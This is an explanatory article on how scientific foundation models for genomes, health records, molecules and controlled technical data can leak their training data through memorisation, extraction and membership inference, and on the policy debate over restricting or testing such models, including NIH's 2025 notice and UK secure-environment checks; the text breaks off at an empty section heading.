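# Leakage of Sensitive Training Data from Scientific Foundation Models

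## How a scientific model can give away the data it was trained on

A scientific foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad scientific data and then adapt to many tasks. Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" for systems such as the language model GPT-3, but *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) points out that the idea does not depend on language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists proteins, molecules, materials, genomes and weather among the subjects that now have such models. Some of their training data is controlled, meaning that only approved people may see it because of privacy, trade secrecy, export law or classification. An outside user is someone who may query or download a model but lacks approval to see its training data. Leakage is whatever an outside user can learn about the controlled data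 through the model.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, called pretraining, developers hide part of each record or cut it short, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the missing part well. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so the datasets can be very large. The second stage, called fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Controlled data often enters here, when a laboratory fine-tunes a public model on records it is not allowed to publish.

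*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from every domain of life. Its developers published the weights, code and training data, so the base model has no secret training data to leak. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) describes MIST, a family of models pretrained on up to 6 billion molecules written as strings of text. The models were then fine-tuned to predict more than 400 properties, in some cases from only about 180 labelled examples.

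*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which were trained on 115 billion medical events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, from the de-identified records of 118 million patients. Given one patient's history, Comet generates possible continuations. Only health systems that contribute records to Cosmos, the database behind Comet, may use its data and the applications built on it. In physical simulation, the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) describes Aurora, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on more than a million hours of geophysical data. Aurora forecasts weather, air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks with less computation than conventional numerical forecasts.

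### Four kinds of controlled data

Human genomes and health records are the most personal kind of training data. A leaked genome, unlike a stolen card number, can't be replaced. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* that a few hundred genetic variants, checked against consumer genealogy databases, are enough to identify most individuals. A database covering about 2% of a population holds a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population. Removing names from the data does little to prevent this kind of matching. Because relatives share DNA, a leak also exposes parents, siblings and children who never agreed to take part.

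The harm from a leaked health record depends on what the record contains. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) contrast a patient's HIV status with a low white blood cell count, which would embarrass few people. They identify infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness as the most damaging diagnoses to expose, because of the stigma attached to them.

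The harm from leaking data on proprietary molecules is commercial. The drug company Eli Lilly offers selected biotechnology firms the use of models trained on its own research through its TuneLab platform. Drug Discovery News reported that the first release drew on data from hundreds of thousands of molecules, whose cost or value the company put at more than $1 billion. The experimental results are often more secret than the structures. Chemists can list billions of structures that a supplier could make, but only the firm that ran the experiments knows which of the molecules it tested were toxic to the liver. A competitor who recovered those results would save the cost of the experiments. Disclosing a new structure early can also spoil a patent application. According to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*, TuneLab protects both sides through federated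 learning, in which each party trains a shared model on its own computers and passes on changes to the model instead of raw data. This keeps the records on each party's computers, but it doesn't establish how much of them the shared model retains.

Export-controlled technical data is information that a government restricts people from sending abroad, such as the drawings, process settings and test results needed to build a jet engine or a satellite component. Much of it is unclassified, so an engineer may work with it without a security clearance. If it leaks, a foreign government or company may gain a capability that export controls were meant to delay. The organisation that released it may also face penalties, even if the data never left the country, because US law can treat a release to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export".

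Governments classify information whose disclosure could damage national security. To see it, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know". The National Academies report that the US nuclear weapons laboratories are exploring foundation models tuned with classified weapons science, and that the need-to-know rule applies even within a secure laboratory. A model could therefore leak data to a cleared colleague who has no need to know it. A single model trained on several restricted projects could also combine information that the rule keeps separate, and the Academies' committee considers it an open question whether any training method can mathematically rule this out.

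### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training records, beyond the general patterns in the data. Training raises the probability the model assigns to every record in the dataset. Some of that increase comes from learning general patterns, which raises the probability of similar records outside the dataset just as much. Memorisation is the remaining increase, which is specific to the training record. It tends to grow when the same record appears several times, since each appearance adjusts the weights in the same direction.

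Better training may not be able to remove memorisation without making a model less accurate. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites a proof by Vitaly Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. The proof concerns data with many rare cases, where the model may have only one example to learn from. Medical and genetic data contain many such cases, which are also the easiest to trace to a person.

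Extraction means recovering the content of training records from a model. Tonekaboni and colleagues give a strict definition for patient records. A user supplies a series of medical codes, the model generates more codes, and extraction has occurred if the combined series appears in a real training record. Looser definitions also count partial or approximate matches. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish extraction from model inversion, in which an attacker starts from an output, such as a diagnosis, and searches for an input that would produce it. NIST notes that early inversion attacks on classifiers tend to recover a typical member of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training records.

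Membership inference is judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and wants to learn only whether it was used for training. This can be enough to do harm. If the training data came from a study in which every patient had the same rare disease, an attacker who confirms that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. The idea comes from genetics and is older than foundation models. Nemecek and colleagues recount that Nils Homer's group showed they could detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample even when that DNA made up only 0.1% of the mixture. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting public access to summary statistics from genetic studies.

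The simplest test for membership measures the model's prediction error on a record and treats an unusually low error as a sign that the record was in the training data. But some records are easy to predict, so a stretch of DNA that nearly all humans share will produce a low error whether or not a particular person's copy was in the dataset. Stronger tests correct for this by training reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles more. Overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, makes these attacks easier, but Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that membership can leak without it.

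If an attacker successfully extracts a record from a model, that record was in the training data. But an attacker may be able to infer that a record was in the training data even if the model never reproduces any records, so a developer who tries to extract records and fails has not ruled out membership inference.

Testers also need to rule out coincidence. A DNA model that produces a sequence from its training data may have generated it from general patterns rather than memorised it. To avoid this doubt, developers can plant a canary, an artificial and often random record, in the training data and measure whether the model memorises it. General patterns cannot predict a random string, so a model that strongly favours the planted string over similar ones must have retained it. Nemecek and colleagues repeated their canaries different numbers of times to measure how memorisation grows with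 duplication. Only someone who controls training can run such a test.

### Stored records, inferences and retrieved documents

A sensitive statement in a model's answer may be an ordinary inference rather than a leaked training record. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good medical model should suggest tuberculosis. If the same patient presents only with high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model still suggests tuberculosis because that patient's diagnosis was in the training data, it has leaked a record. In their own tests, their model inferred HIV from a laboratory result showing very few CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell. A doctor might have suspected the same, because low counts are common in people with HIV.

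In principle, researchers can test whether a prediction about a patient came from that patient's data or from general knowledge by removing the patient from the dataset and training the model again. If the retrained model makes the same prediction, it came from general knowledge. Retraining a large model for every suspicious answer is far too expensive, so researchers use approximations.

A model can still do harm by inferring sensitive information. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes language models that deduce a person's age or location from innocuous text, and research tools that assemble scattered facts from the web. The scientific equivalent would be a model trained on a thousand test reports that correctly predicts the outcome of a test none of them describes. For the owner of a trade secret or a weapon design, this might be as bad as a stolen report, but deleting any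 one of the thousand reports would barely change the prediction. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change what training produces, so it protects single records but does not suppress a conclusion that many records support together.

A system can also leak documents it retrieves to answer a question, even if they were never in the model's training data. Many systems search a collection of files when a user asks a question and paste the relevant passages into the model's input. NIST warns that users can get such a system to repeat database rows or text from a PDF just by asking, even when its designers meant it only to summarise them. The owner can fix this with ordinary file permissions, by letting the system search only files the user is allowed to read. Deleting a file from the collection removes it immediately, whereas deleting it from a training archive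 does not change a model that has already learned from it.

Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers have paid too much attention to memorisation. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection of users' conversations, while less than 8% dealt with inference, aggregation and leaks through AI agents. Their criticism applies best to chatbots, whose training text comes largely from the public web. It applies less to a model of hospital records or unpublished drug tests, where the training data itself is secret. But there is still much less research on what a scientific model might infer than on what it might repeat.

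### What an outside user can see

How much a model leaks also depends on how people reach it.

| Access | What the outside user receives | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | An answer, such as a label, a generated sequence or a simulated patient history | Vet users, limit and log queries, filter answers, withdraw the model |
| Output probabilities | The answer and the probability the model assigns to it and to the alternatives | The same, and round or withhold the probabilities |
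| Downloaded weights | The whole model, including its internal calculations | Rely on a licence or contract |

Probabilities help an attacker because membership inference depends on small differences in confidence, which a bare answer hides. Withholding the probabilities reduces the risk but does not remove it. NIST lists membership attacks that need only labels, and if a model samples its answers randomly, a user can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Waxler and colleagues obtain Comet's forecasts in much the same way, by simulating a patient's future repeatedly and counting how often an event occurs. Limiting the number of queries therefore matters even if the owner never displays a probability.

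Withholding probabilities can also make a scientific model less useful, which may not be true of a chatbot. A DNA model that returned no probabilities would lose one of its main uses, because a common way to judge whether a mutation is harmful is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the sequence with and without it. Other scientific models return an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the input for further analysis. An embedding contains more information than an answer alone, and Tonekaboni and colleagues test embeddings separately because a second model trained on them may be able to recover a diagnosis.

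Someone who downloads a model's weights can do everything a remote user can, without usage limits or monitoring. They can also inspect the model's internal activity and train it further. NIST describes an attack that used fine-tuning to recover personal information from a model's original training data. Released weights cannot be recalled, so a model that passes every test on the day of release remains available to people who later invent better attacks. Restricting users to remote access gives only partial protection, because a user can sometimes build a working imitation of the model from its answers and study that instead.

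The attacker's prior knowledge also matters. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran their tests with no information about a patient, then with basic facts such as age and sex, and then with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record. A hospital employee or former spouse might know some of those codes, but a stranger would not. A claim that a model "does not leak" needs to specify what the attacker can see and already knows.

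### Why the false-positive rate matters more than average accuracy

A membership test can miss training records and flag records that were never in the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. The chance that a flagged record is really a training record depends on both rates and on how common training records are among the records tested.

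Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so that a member is ten times as likely to be flagged. Someone runs it on a million candidates, of whom one in 1,000 is a member. There are 1,000 members, and the attack flags 10 of them. There are 999,000 non-members, and it flags 999 of those. Of 1,009 flags only 10 are correct, or about 1%. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the general formula is:

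share of flags that are correct = (true-positive rate × p) ÷ (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Catching more members makes an attack more reliable only up to a point. If an attack flagged all 1,000 members but also 0.1% of the non-members, about half of its flags would be correct. The original attack, which catches only 10 members, would be equally reliable if its false-positive rate fell to 0.001%.

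Average accuracy doesn't show any of this. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the original attack classifies 50.45% of records correctly, which looks like guessing. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members scores 60%, which looks better, but on the million candidates it would produce 400,200 flags, of which only 600, or about 0.15%, are correct. An attack that flags 1% of members and no non-members has an average accuracy of only 50.5%, but against a study with 10,000 participants it would identify 100 people with certainty. This is why researchers report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and why Nemecek and colleagues consider that measure especially suitable for genomes, where one correct identification is already a serious breach.

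An attacker may start with far better odds than one in 1,000, because the proportion of members among the candidates is not a property of the model. An insurer might already have reason to think there is a 50% chance that a certain customer took part in a study of an inherited disease. If the customer had taken part, the original attack would miss them 99 times out of 100. But if it did flag them, it would be right about 91% of the time.

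## The case for restricting a model as tightly as its data

One response to these risks is to require approval to obtain a model if people need approval to see the records it was trained on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research and oversees large repositories of human genomes, has required this since March 2025 for generative models, which can produce new data resembling their training data. Some British data holders have similar rules.

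### Why nobody can undo a release

NIH protects genomes mainly by controlling who has them. Scientists who want controlled data must sign NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement with their institution. They describe a project and name the people who will work on it, and a committee decides whether to grant access. If it does, those people become "Approved Users" for a year at a time. They promise to use the data only for that project, not to try to identify the people it came from, and to report any breach within 24 hours. A collaborator at another university must apply separately. NIH can cut off users who break the terms, and everyone must destroy their copies when the project ends.

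These controls work only if NIH knows who holds the data. Once a laboratory posts a model's weights online, people who haven't signed the agreement can download them and pass them on. NIH can't revoke their access or order them to delete their copies, and those copies remain even if the laboratory takes its own file down. NIH doesn't state this argument in the agreement, but it follows from how the agreement works.

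The same problem affects the promises made to participants. Institutions that submit genomes can limit their use to what participants consented to. Approved Users must respect those limits, but nobody can hold an anonymous downloader to them. Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled repositories, but they could still download a public model.

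Attacks also improve, and in genetics they have already succeeded against data that scientists thought was safe to share. Homer's work on pooled DNA was an early case. When NIH adopted its main policy on genomic data in 2014, The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reported that researchers had since deduced participants' identities from anonymised datasets such as the 1000 Genomes Project. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that as research advances, genomic information once thought unidentifiable may become more significant as personal data.

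Because people can't change their genomes, attackers have decades to find a method that works. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2% chance that someone invents an effective attack on a particular model. The chance that this happens within n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 33% over 20 years and 64% over 50. If the owner had only let people query the model through a website, it could close the site when the attack appeared, but if it had published the weights, it could do nothing. The leak might then also expose children born after their parent gave consent.

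The number of people a leak could harm is also growing. In June 2026 NIH announced that its All of Us research programme now offered scientists more than 535,000 whole genomes, linked to nearly 482,000 health records. If a genome is linked to a health record, an attacker who identified the person it came from might also learn their diagnoses.

Data holders also find a model harder to check than an ordinary research result. Many British health datasets are held in trusted research environments, secure computer systems where researchers can analyse records but not take them away. Staff inspect each result before it leaves. DARE UK, a British programme on research with sensitive data, says these checks were developed for summaries such as trends and graphs, and that releasing trained AI models adds risk. Staff can see that a table cell describes only two patients, but they cannot inspect a billion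 model weights in the same way.

Some of these environments therefore let no models out. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train a model inside the environment and export its test statistics and suitable outputs, but not the model. UK LLC (2025), which holds data from long-running population studies, lets researchers bring AI models in but does not currently let them take any out.

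### NIH's notice of March 2025

NIH set out its rule on 28 March 2025 in a short notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. The notice starts from a term already in the agreement, which bars Approved Users from giving controlled data, or any "Data Derivative", to anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written permission. A Data Derivative is data made from the controlled data, such as an imputed dataset, in which software fills in unmeasured stretches of DNA by comparison with other people's genomes. Pasting controlled data into a public AI tool breaks this term because it gives the data to an outsider.

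NIH then classifies generative models that Approved Users develop from controlled data, including the models' weights, as Data Derivatives. The rest of the rule depends on this classification. The agreement defines derivatives to include any data that NIH explicitly designates as derivatives, so NIH did not have to show that a model's weights contain anyone's genome.

Because of this classification, Approved Users may share the model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. They may still train generative models if NIH has approved that use of the data. They can also ask to renew an expiring project so that they can keep using the model until NIH issues further guidance.

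For example, a laboratory that trains a DNA model on controlled genomes to predict which mutations cause heart disease can publish its findings, as the agreement strongly encourages. It can send the weights to a partner at another university who has NIH approval for the same project, but it can't post them online for other scientists to check or build on. When the project ends, the laboratory must delete the model, however much it cost to train.

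The wording leaves some cases unclear. The agreement lets an institution keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data it needs to support published results, but NIH does not explain whether a model could qualify. NIH also does not say whether the ban on sharing "the model" covers a laboratory that keeps the weights on its own server and answers queries from outsiders. In one sentence, NIH lists training among the activities that may risk disclosure and therefore violate the agreement, although it permits training further down.

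### What NIH has asked and proposed since

NIH presented the restriction as temporary from the start. Two months after the notice, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the rule as a pause and gave memorisation and leakage as the reason. It asked the public how serious the risk was, particularly for large collections of human genomes. It also asked which privacy technologies might reduce it and what other protections might work. Comments closed on 16 July 2025.

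NIH imposed the pause because genomic models might behave like language models, but it had little direct evidence about whether they do. Of the five pieces of research its request listed as examples, three concern language models, two review privacy techniques for medicine, and none tests a model trained on DNA.

NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, published in December 2025, deals with the separate question of what data should need approval. It lists 11 types of human data that NIH-funded institutions would have to protect, including genomes, protein measurements, personal health data, individual clinical trial records and images of the face or head. An institution could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly consented and a review had found the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. NIH took comments until 18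 March 2026.

The draft contains no provision on generative models. If NIH adopted it, more data would become controlled, but the rules for models trained on that data would not change. In its comments, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. Approved scientists could then check one another's models without anyone releasing them.

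The draft's proposal on imputation servers suggests how NIH might eventually handle remote access to models. An imputation server uses a reference collection of genomes to fill gaps in the genetic data that scientists upload, so they benefit from the controlled genomes without seeing them. NIH currently allows this only in limited cases, such as the TOPMed server, which encrypts its results and deletes the data after seven days. The draft would let Approved Users run their own servers on three conditions: they protect the underlying genomes against disclosure and known kinds of attack, they meet NIH's security standards, and NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the server. NIH could apply similar conditions to a generative model that outsiders can query but not download, though it has not proposed this.

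By early December 2026, 20 months after the March 2025 notice, NIH appears to have issued neither the promised guidance on sharing models nor a final version of the draft policy. The notice therefore remains the rule. Boja (2026), in *Data Sharing in Digital Age*, a slide presentation from NIH's National Cancer Institute, listed the notice's restrictions as current policy and labelled the topic "pre-decisional". NIH's *Comment Form* for the request for information, last updated in June 2026, noted that comments had closed but didn't link to any resulting guidance. NIH did publish advice on AI around that time, but it concerns the use of AI tools in grant applications and research (University of Maine, *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI*, 2026).

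The rule also has a narrow legal base. NIH's standard access terms for its controlled repositories, written in September 2025, prohibited users from passing on the datasets and required them to destroy the datasets at the end of a project, but did not mention derivatives or models. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), which applies to people who build tools and infrastructure for the repositories, does restrict derivatives. It gives imputed datasets and single-letter DNA variants as examples but does not mention AI models. The 2025 notice is still the basis for classifying models as derivatives.

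### Objections to the rule and the precautionary replies

The notice applies only to generative models. It doesn't cover a model that predicts a person's risk of diabetes from their genome, even though predictive models can leak training data too. The two kinds are also hard to separate, because biologists use the same DNA model to generate sequences and to score mutations. A laboratory can also fine-tune a generative model into one that only predicts, and NIH has not said whether the notice covers the resulting model.

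A defender of the rule can reply that NIH started with models built to imitate their training data, where the danger is most obvious, and that it can designate other models as derivatives later. Genomics England already goes further and bans the export of trained models of any kind. But a simple predictor may be little more than a list of how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a disease, and NIH's draft policy gives summary results of this kind as an example of data that typically should not need controls. If NIH restricted every trained model, it would have to explain why putting these results in a model makes them unsafe.

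NIH also has not set an acceptable level of leakage. It treats a model trained on a few controlled genomes among millions of public sequences the same as one fine-tuned on data from 200 patients with a rare disease. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* is less sweeping. It requires researchers to judge whether a trained model could retrieve participants' data, generate equivalent data or otherwise substitute for the dataset. If it could, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as sharing the data and forbids it. Models that can do none of these things could still be shared, although UK Biobank gives no numerical threshold either.

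The precautionary answer is that a threshold is useful only if the test behind it is reliable, and NIH had no agreed test in March 2025. A model could score well because the testers used weak attacks or assumed an attacker who knew very little. This is a good reason to wait for a testing standard before setting a threshold, but it becomes less persuasive the longer NIH waits. NIH asked for help with these questions, and by December 2026 it had had the responses for more than 16 months.

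Researchers who want to release models that pass a leakage test object most that passing makes no difference. A laboratory that tries every known attack and recovers nothing faces the same restrictions as one whose model reproduces whole genomes. Defenders of the rule reply that wrongly releasing a leaky model is worse than wrongly holding back a safe one, which delays science but can be corrected the next year, because NIH can't undo a release. A clean test today is weak evidence of how a model will withstand the attacks of 2040, so it does not remove the reason for caution.

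This is a strong argument for delaying release but a weaker one for requiring deletion. If NIH later relaxes the rule, a laboratory that destroyed its model at the end of a project would have to pay to train it again before releasing it. Renewing the project avoids this, but only if the laboratory keeps applying and NIH keeps agreeing. NIH could keep later release possible more cheaply by storing finished models in its own controlled repositories. Under the agreement, NIH can already have derivatives transferred there before a project closes.

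The argument from future attacks is also weaker for a model trained with differential privacy, because that guarantee holds even against methods nobody has invented yet. The notice makes no exception for such models. A defender can still point out that the protection ranges from strong to almost worthless depending on epsilon, the number that sets its strength, and NIH has not said what value it would accept.

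## The case for releasing models that pass a leakage test

Models trained on controlled data can leak very different amounts, so some scientists and data holders would rather test each model and release those that leak little. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records and compares each new case with them, so anyone who downloads it also gets the data. A regression model with 20 coefficients of 32 bits each holds 640 bits, about as much as 80 characters of text. If it were fitted to 100,000 patients, it could contain at most a tiny fraction of their records, though it might still reveal something about one very unusual patient. Large neural networks can fall anywhere between these extremes.

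Developers know which records they trained their model on, so they can estimate how much it leaks by attacking it and counting how often the attack is right. An outside user running the same attack usually couldn't tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones. Under a blanket ban on release, the developers' estimates would go unused.

A ban also hinders science and medicine. Medical models often do worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data, so scientists elsewhere need to test them on their own patients. UK LLC forbids researchers to take models out of its environment, though it acknowledges that they want to do so for outside validation and clinical use.

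Less wealthy groups may lose the most if models are withheld. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, scientists from a large study of adolescent brain development put the cost of meeting a federal data security standard, which has 110 requirements, at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per institution. Eileen Crimmins of the University of Southern California wrote that the standard had stopped her team's genetic research for six months because they could not find a computing system that was both secure and powerful enough. These complaints were about access to data, but they also support releasing models, because a group that could not afford to hold the genomes could still use a model trained on them.

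### What researchers asked NIH for

NIH has published comments from its 2025 request on generative AI and from its later consultation on the draft data policy, which drew 142 submissions by March 2026. The draft did not mention trained models, but several organisations did. Most of these organisations asked NIH for clear rules rather than asking it to allow the release of models.

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which develops standards for sharing genetic data, asked NIH to explain "under what conditions trained models may be shared". It also warned that trained models can leak, and suggested secure environments where scientists analyse data without exporting it. The Broad Institute, a large genomics centre in Massachusetts, urged NIH to release its AI policy immediately but did not say what the policy should allow. It said the delay was keeping scientists from making the best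 use of the data.

Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit that runs data-sharing platforms, came closer to supporting release. It asked NIH to distinguish model weights that retain information about individuals from weights that work more like a summary of a population. It also proposed five access tiers, under which anyone could see summary results but the most sensitive data would never leave a secure system. Sage did not propose a leakage test, but such a test is one way to decide which tier a model belongs in.

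The Association of American Medical Colleges wanted NIH to control derivative datasets only where someone had identified a security or privacy risk. The association did not mention models, but NIH classifies generative models trained on controlled genomes as derivatives. If NIH applied the same principle to these models, a laboratory could share its model unless someone had identified such a risk.

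The company dbTwin made a similar proposal for synthetic patient data, which a model generates to resemble real records. It wanted the data shared openly if a privacy report showed that nobody could trace the synthetic records back to real patients. dbTwin also claimed that such data contain no real patient's signature. That claim is too strong, because a generative model can reproduce a record it has memorised, and the privacy report would have to rule this out.

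Other groups asked for better ways to work inside secure environments. AMIA wanted NIH to confirm that secure data enclaves and federated analysis would satisfy the agency's policy. The Digital Twins for Health Society, which promotes computer simulations of individual patients, wanted repositories to store models next to their data and record each version and its inputs. These changes would help approved scientists replicate one another's work, but they would do little for a clinic that lacks approval.

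Li-San Wang, who works at a repository of Alzheimer's disease genetics, argued that limits on the use of data should apply equally to models trained on it. If participants had agreed only to research on dementia, for example, nobody would be allowed to use the resulting model to study schizophrenia. A leakage test doesn't address this objection, because even if a model revealed nothing about any participant, people who downloaded it from a public website could use it for purposes the participants had never accepted.

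### How a secure environment checks a model

Some British data holders already decide case by case whether to release a model. Between January and August 2022, the GRAIMATTER project worked out how they might do this. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) sets out its advice by stage, starting before a research project begins. Early planning matters because choosing a safer kind of model is easier than repairing a leaky one later.

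*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes free software for these checks, now called *SACRO-ML*. One part adds safeguards to common types of model and assesses whether the way a researcher trains them is likely to cause leakage. The other runs simulated attacks on the finished model. The SACRO project later took over this work and built tools that coordinate the attacks when a researcher asks to export a model, then give staff a report and a recommendation.

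The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee describes its procedure for exporting models from its secure environment in *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. Suppose a team wants to train a model there that predicts kidney disease in people with diabetes, then give it to a hospital. At the start of the project, HIC asks about the team's plans and may have them fill in a form about the model. When the team asks to export the model, HIC checks that the form is still accurate.

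HIC then discusses the risks with the team, makes sure they have signed an up-to-date user agreement, and checks how the training data was pseudonymised. Because the hospital is a third party, HIC may also require a contract. It looks for the relevant ethical approvals and may need a data protection impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to the people in the data.

Next, a technical expert with full access to the model's weights attacks it, using a second AI model designed for such attacks to produce numerical estimates of the risk that someone could recreate the original records. HIC tries several kinds of attack and judges the model by the worst case. It also asks for the model's file size and a standard measure of its accuracy. A surprisingly large file might contain stored data, and surprisingly high accuracy might indicate overfitting, though HIC doesn't explain how it uses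 these figures.

HIC may then release the model or refuse. It sets no numerical pass mark, so the decision depends on staff judgement. HIC keeps the evidence on file for later audits. Its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* explains that staff estimate the risk that a model contains individual-level data, whereas in traditional checks they look for "definite proof of individual level data".

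UK Biobank relies on the team that trained a model to check whether it could be used in place of participants' data. If the team finds that it could not, the team may share the model on terms the team chooses, but must also return the trained parameters to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other approved researchers. This makes sharing easy, but it leaves the decision to people who want the model to pass.

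UK Biobank has since tightened its export controls for a different reason. After participants' health data appeared for sale on a Chinese website in 2026, it suspended access to its research platform while it introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files, as Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reported. The limit could make it harder to export large models, including safe ones. UK Biobank also planned to introduce an automated checking system around the end of the year to stop participants' data from leaving, but this system may not recognise records stored in a model's weights.

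Elsewhere, researchers can't take a model out even if it passes a leakage test. Genomics England won't approve a project that aims to train a model for export, although it is reviewing this rule. The May 2026 version of UK LLC's policy bars researchers from bringing trained models in or taking them out. UK LLC expects to relax the ban on bringing models in as people understand the risks better.

### Whether a pass is good enough

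If a model passes a check like HIC's, the attacks that the expert tried have failed. Someone may later succeed with an attack that the expert left out or that didn't yet exist. Checking models is also still a specialist activity with many unresolved issues, according to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper written for managers of such environments. A small data holder may have nobody who can tell a thorough test from a weak one. DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and Artificial Intelligence AI Model Risk Assessment* (2023) described helping secure environments release models as a "long-term challenge".

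Supporters of release can answer that data holders already publish other results without proof that they are safe. Genetic databases report how many people carry each variant, even when the number is one. The American Society of Human Genetics told NIH that sharing these counts is essential for research and that experience from many large projects shows a very low risk of identifying anyone. The Broad Institute agreed, noting that about 80% of the variants in ClinVar, a public database that doctors use to interpret genetic tests, each came from one laboratory, probably because they had turned up in only one person or family. If databases hid rare variants, they would be much less useful for diagnosing rare diseases.

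However, data holders accept different levels of risk. The geneticists' society complained that the All of Us programme withholds counts below 20 unless it approves an exception. NIH restricted summary statistics after Homer's study of pooled DNA, but its draft policy would typically leave them open.

This comparison weakens the argument that models need special treatment because nobody can undo a release. Nobody can recall a published variant count either, and the geneticists' society still wants to publish counts of one. But anyone can see what a count discloses by reading it, which is not possible with a large model's weights. Geneticists have also studied attacks on such statistics since Homer's work, while attacks on scientific models have a much shorter history. The comparison therefore supports releasing models based on assessed risk, but it does not show that current tests assess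 that risk well enough.

Testers have some advantages over a real attacker. HIC's expert can inspect the weights, and a data holder can compare the results of an attack with the training records. If an attack fails even with this help, a stranger using the same method would probably fail too. A future attacker may have better methods, but a model that resists a strong attacker with inside knowledge is still a much better candidate for release than one that barely passes a weak test.

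### The points in dispute

Some people want a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, and would not accept a ban or a test instead. Stephen Rosenfeld, of a research ethics board, suggested that NIH recommend or require such techniques for data, because institutions would not otherwise accept the cost and inconvenience. Applied to models, this would mean releasing only those trained with a strong enough guarantee.

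People disagree about whether leakage found in other models carries over to scientific ones. Much of the evidence comes from language models, and NIH relied on that evidence when it paused the sharing of genomic models. Supporters of testing each model can reply that measuring leakage directly is better than drawing an analogy with a chatbot. But testers have to borrow attacks from earlier research, and an attack designed for text may miss leakage in a model of DNA. The guarantee provided by differential privacy depends least on whether the evidence carries over, because it limits each record's influence whatever the model is trained on.

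That protection may make a model less accurate, because training with differential privacy adds random noise. The company GenoBank.io told NIH that such noise is "fundamentally incompatible" with filling in missing genetic data for patient care, where a mistake could affect a diagnosis. It recommended blockchain signatures instead, but these control who may use a system, not what its answers reveal. There is little reason to rely on a leakage test alone if the loss of accuracy is small, but requiring a privacy guarantee when the loss is large could keep a model out of clinics almost as effectively as a ban.

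The law may also rule out leaks that scientists would tolerate. Both a leakage test and a differential privacy guarantee leave some risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. UK Biobank's rule sets no numerical threshold and covers models that could retrieve even part of a participant's data. For export-controlled technology, a single leaked specification could matter more than a low average leakage rate.

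Supporters of release treat a failed attack in a leakage test as evidence that the risk is low, and the more powerful the attack, the stronger the evidence. Supporters of a ban say that a failed attack provides little evidence about attacks that do not exist yet. Those who want a guarantee agree, but would release a model if its developers could prove a limit on what any attack could reveal about one person's record.

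## What tests on general language models have found

Researchers began testing general language models for leakage before they tested scientific ones, so both sides of the dispute over sharing scientific models cite this earlier work. General models learn mostly from web pages, books and code. Much of this text is public, so testers can often check whether a passage was in the training data, and most leaks do less harm than a leak of patient records would.

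### Extraction from open and commercial models

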